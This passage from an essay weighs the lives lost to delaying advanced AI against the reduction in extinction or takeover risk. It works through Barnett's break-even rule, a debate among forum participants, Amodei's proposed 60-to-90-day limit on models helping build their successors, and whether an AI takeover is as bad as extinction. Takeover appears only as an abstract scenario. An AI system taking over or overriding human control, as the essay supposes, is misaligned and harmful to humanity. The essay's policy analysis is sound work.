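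They also mention very cautious regulation of new technology, which could deny people cures for diseases. A few dollars a year from each voter wouldn't make up for the loss of those cures.

### The price of a year's delay

Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to 680 million preventable deaths, or 8.3% of everyone alive. He assumes an average of 68 million deaths a year, between today's 63 million and the 74 million expected in 2035. He also supposes that the delay would halve the risk of extinction, from 2% to 1%, which would save 82 million lives in expectation. On these figures, the delay would lead to about eight times as many deaths as it would prevent.

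His figures imply a general rule. If *N* people are alive, *D* of them die each year whom AI would have saved, and a delay of *d* years lowers the risk of extinction by Δ, the delay saves Δ × *N* lives and costs *D* × *d*. It is worthwhile if

Δ / *d* > *D* / *N* = 68 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.83%.

So each year of delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. In Barnett's example, a year of delay lowers the risk by 0.1 points. Barnett took the 2% from an old post by another participant in the discussion, who replied that it had been a lower bound he thought easy to defend. He expected a pause to cut the risk by notably more than one point a year, which would exceed the 0.8 points needed.

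The rule's largest assumption is that AI would prevent all of those deaths, and do so as soon as it arrived. The timing matters less, because even if cures took ten years to reach everyone, a year's delay would still push them back by a year. The number of deaths resulting from a delay is directly proportional to the share that AI would prevent. The rule also assumes that nobody would find the same cures during the delay, perhaps with the help of weaker AI systems. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

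| Assumption | Fall in risk needed for each year of delay |
|---|---|
| Barnett's own | 0.83 points |
| AI would prevent only half of the deaths | 0.41 points |
| People whom AI saves gain ten years each, while extinction costs people 40 | 0.21 points |
| The risk starts at 50%, so half of the people AI might have saved would die anyway | 0.41 points |
| The danger is a takeover that kills half of humanity | 1.7 points |
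| The end of humanity is as bad as another 8.2 billion deaths | 0.41 points |
| Each of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives counts as much as a present one | 0.0000007 points |

Except for the last row, these changes alter the result by at most a factor of four. Several of them concern medicine, so someone with no interest in the far future could still favour a longer delay than Barnett does because they expect smaller medical gains from AI.

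The yearly death rate among people now alive rises as they grow older. In a related LessWrong discussion, Habryka posted a ChatGPT-generated table in which 8% of them die within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 49% within 30. The first figure is about right, but the other two are far above United Nations population projections, which imply roughly 17% within 20 years and 27% within 30. The table's figures would require an average of 100 million deaths a year over 20 years and more than 130 million a year over 30.

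The error is large enough to matter. If the choice were between launching a risky system today and waiting 30 years for a perfectly safe one, someone who counted only existing people's lives would accept a risk of up to 49% on ChatGPT's figures, but only 27% on the UN's. On the UN's figures, the break-even is about 0.9 percentage points of risk per year of delay for a 30-year delay, and around one point per year for a 40-year delay.

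People also differ widely from the average. Barnett quotes a 4.3% chance that a 25-year-old American man dies before he is 45, which matches official American death rates for 2019. From a purely selfish point of view, that man should welcome a 20-year delay if it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.2 percentage points per year of delay.

### Taking the same gamble again

Habryka rounds the rule to 1% a year and objects that anyone who followed it consistently would probably drive humanity extinct within a century. A 1% chance of extinction every year compounds to a 63% chance over 100 years (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>).

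Greenblatt replied that the gamble need not recur. He doesn't expect many later choices between human control of the future and much longer lives for people now alive, so the rule would rarely matter after this one. The arithmetic supports him if AI delivers the medicine. Bostrom assumes that the yearly risk of dying would fall to 0.07% after a successful launch. Waiting another year before a later gamble would then be justified if it lowered that gamble's risk by only 0.07 percentage points, so people would have good reason to become very cautious.

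But Habryka's objection still applies if the medicine doesn't come. Suppose people accepted a 1% risk to get a powerful AI system and it didn't help against ageing. They would still be dying at 0.8% a year, and under the same rule they would accept another risk for the same promised medicine.

Greenblatt also replies that people can reject Barnett's conclusion without rejecting his rule. Given how dangerous Greenblatt thinks AI is, the rule justifies far more caution than he expects to see. He put the chance that the world will spend and delay as much as the rule justifies at about 7%. He thinks the rule would probably justify waiting around ten years before building AI far beyond human ability. In the meantime, people could use closely controlled systems at about the level of the best human experts, which might prevent many of the deaths that would otherwise occur during the delay. The rule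 would also easily justify huge investments in safety research. He accepts that it wouldn't support the much longer pauses that some people want.

The ten-year wait would have to lower the risk by around eight percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is 2% but quite plausible if it is 30%.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a far shorter delay. Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because he expects great benefits from AI and partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build it first. But he now wants a legal speed limit to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster and faster. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and put off training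 its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026).

On Barnett's assumptions, each wait has a price in lives.

| Wait | Deaths AI would have prevented | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.6 million | 0.03 points |
| Six weeks | 7.8 million | 0.1 points |
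| 60 days | 11 million | 0.14 points |
| 90 days | 17 million | 0.2 points |

Waiting would probably do less harm than this calculation suggests. The proposed limit covers using a new model to build its successor, so hospitals and laboratories could still use that model during the wait. The calculation also assumes each day of waiting delays the final cures by a day, but engineers could do some of the work on the next model in the meantime. However, five waits of 90 days each would add up to more than a year and would need to lower the risk by about one point in total.

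Nobody knows whether a 90-day wait would reduce the risk from AI by 0.2 percentage points. If the risk is 2%, the wait would have to remove a tenth of it, which is a lot to expect from three months of testing. If the risk is 10%, as Hubinger and Hinton think it may be, removing a fiftieth would be enough. So two people who cared only about the living could disagree about Amodei's proposal because they disagreed about the size of the risk. Someone who gave full weight to 10<sup>16</sup> future lives would support it at either level of risk, as long as it reduced the risk at all.

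### When the future decides the answer

Concern for future generations most affects whether a pause is justified when the pause is long and the risk is low. If the risk is 2%, a pause longer than about two and a half years fails Barnett's test even if it removes the risk completely. If the risk is 10%, the limit is about 12 years.

Suppose a 20-year pause would make AI perfectly safe. On the UN's figures, about 17% of the people now alive would die in that time. Let *L* again be the number of present deaths that would be as bad as the end of humanity, over and above the deaths it involves. If the risk without a pause is 10%, the pause is worthwhile when

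10% × (8.2 billion + *L*) > 17% × 8.2 billion, so *L* > about 6 billion.

That is only a little more than the 4.8 billion needed for someone to find extinction uniquely bad in Schubert and colleagues' experiment. If the risk is 2%, *L* has to be above 60 billion. Many people who want humanity to continue might accept the first pause and refuse the second, while a total utilitarian who expected AI to end the future would accept both.

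Spending is less sensitive to all this, but not at every level of risk. With ten years of costs counted in Jones's model, a 1% risk justifies no spending if only people alive today count. Adding one future generation raises the best amount to about 4.9% of GDP a year. At a 10% risk, the same change raises it from 15.8% to 29.5%, so a government spending far less than either amount should spend more in both cases.

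Whether an AI takeover is as bad as extinction also matters most for decisions about delay. If Barnett's ten-year delay lowered the risk of a takeover, rather than extinction, from 2% to 1%, someone who counts only the living should oppose it even more firmly than before, since a takeover might spare half of them. On the total view, with 10<sup>16</sup> lives at stake, the answer depends on *r*, the value of a future run by AI systems divided by the value of one run by humans. The delay is worthwhile if the AI future would be worse by more than about six parts in a million. If the AI future would be even slightly better, someone who holds the total view should favour going ahead at once.
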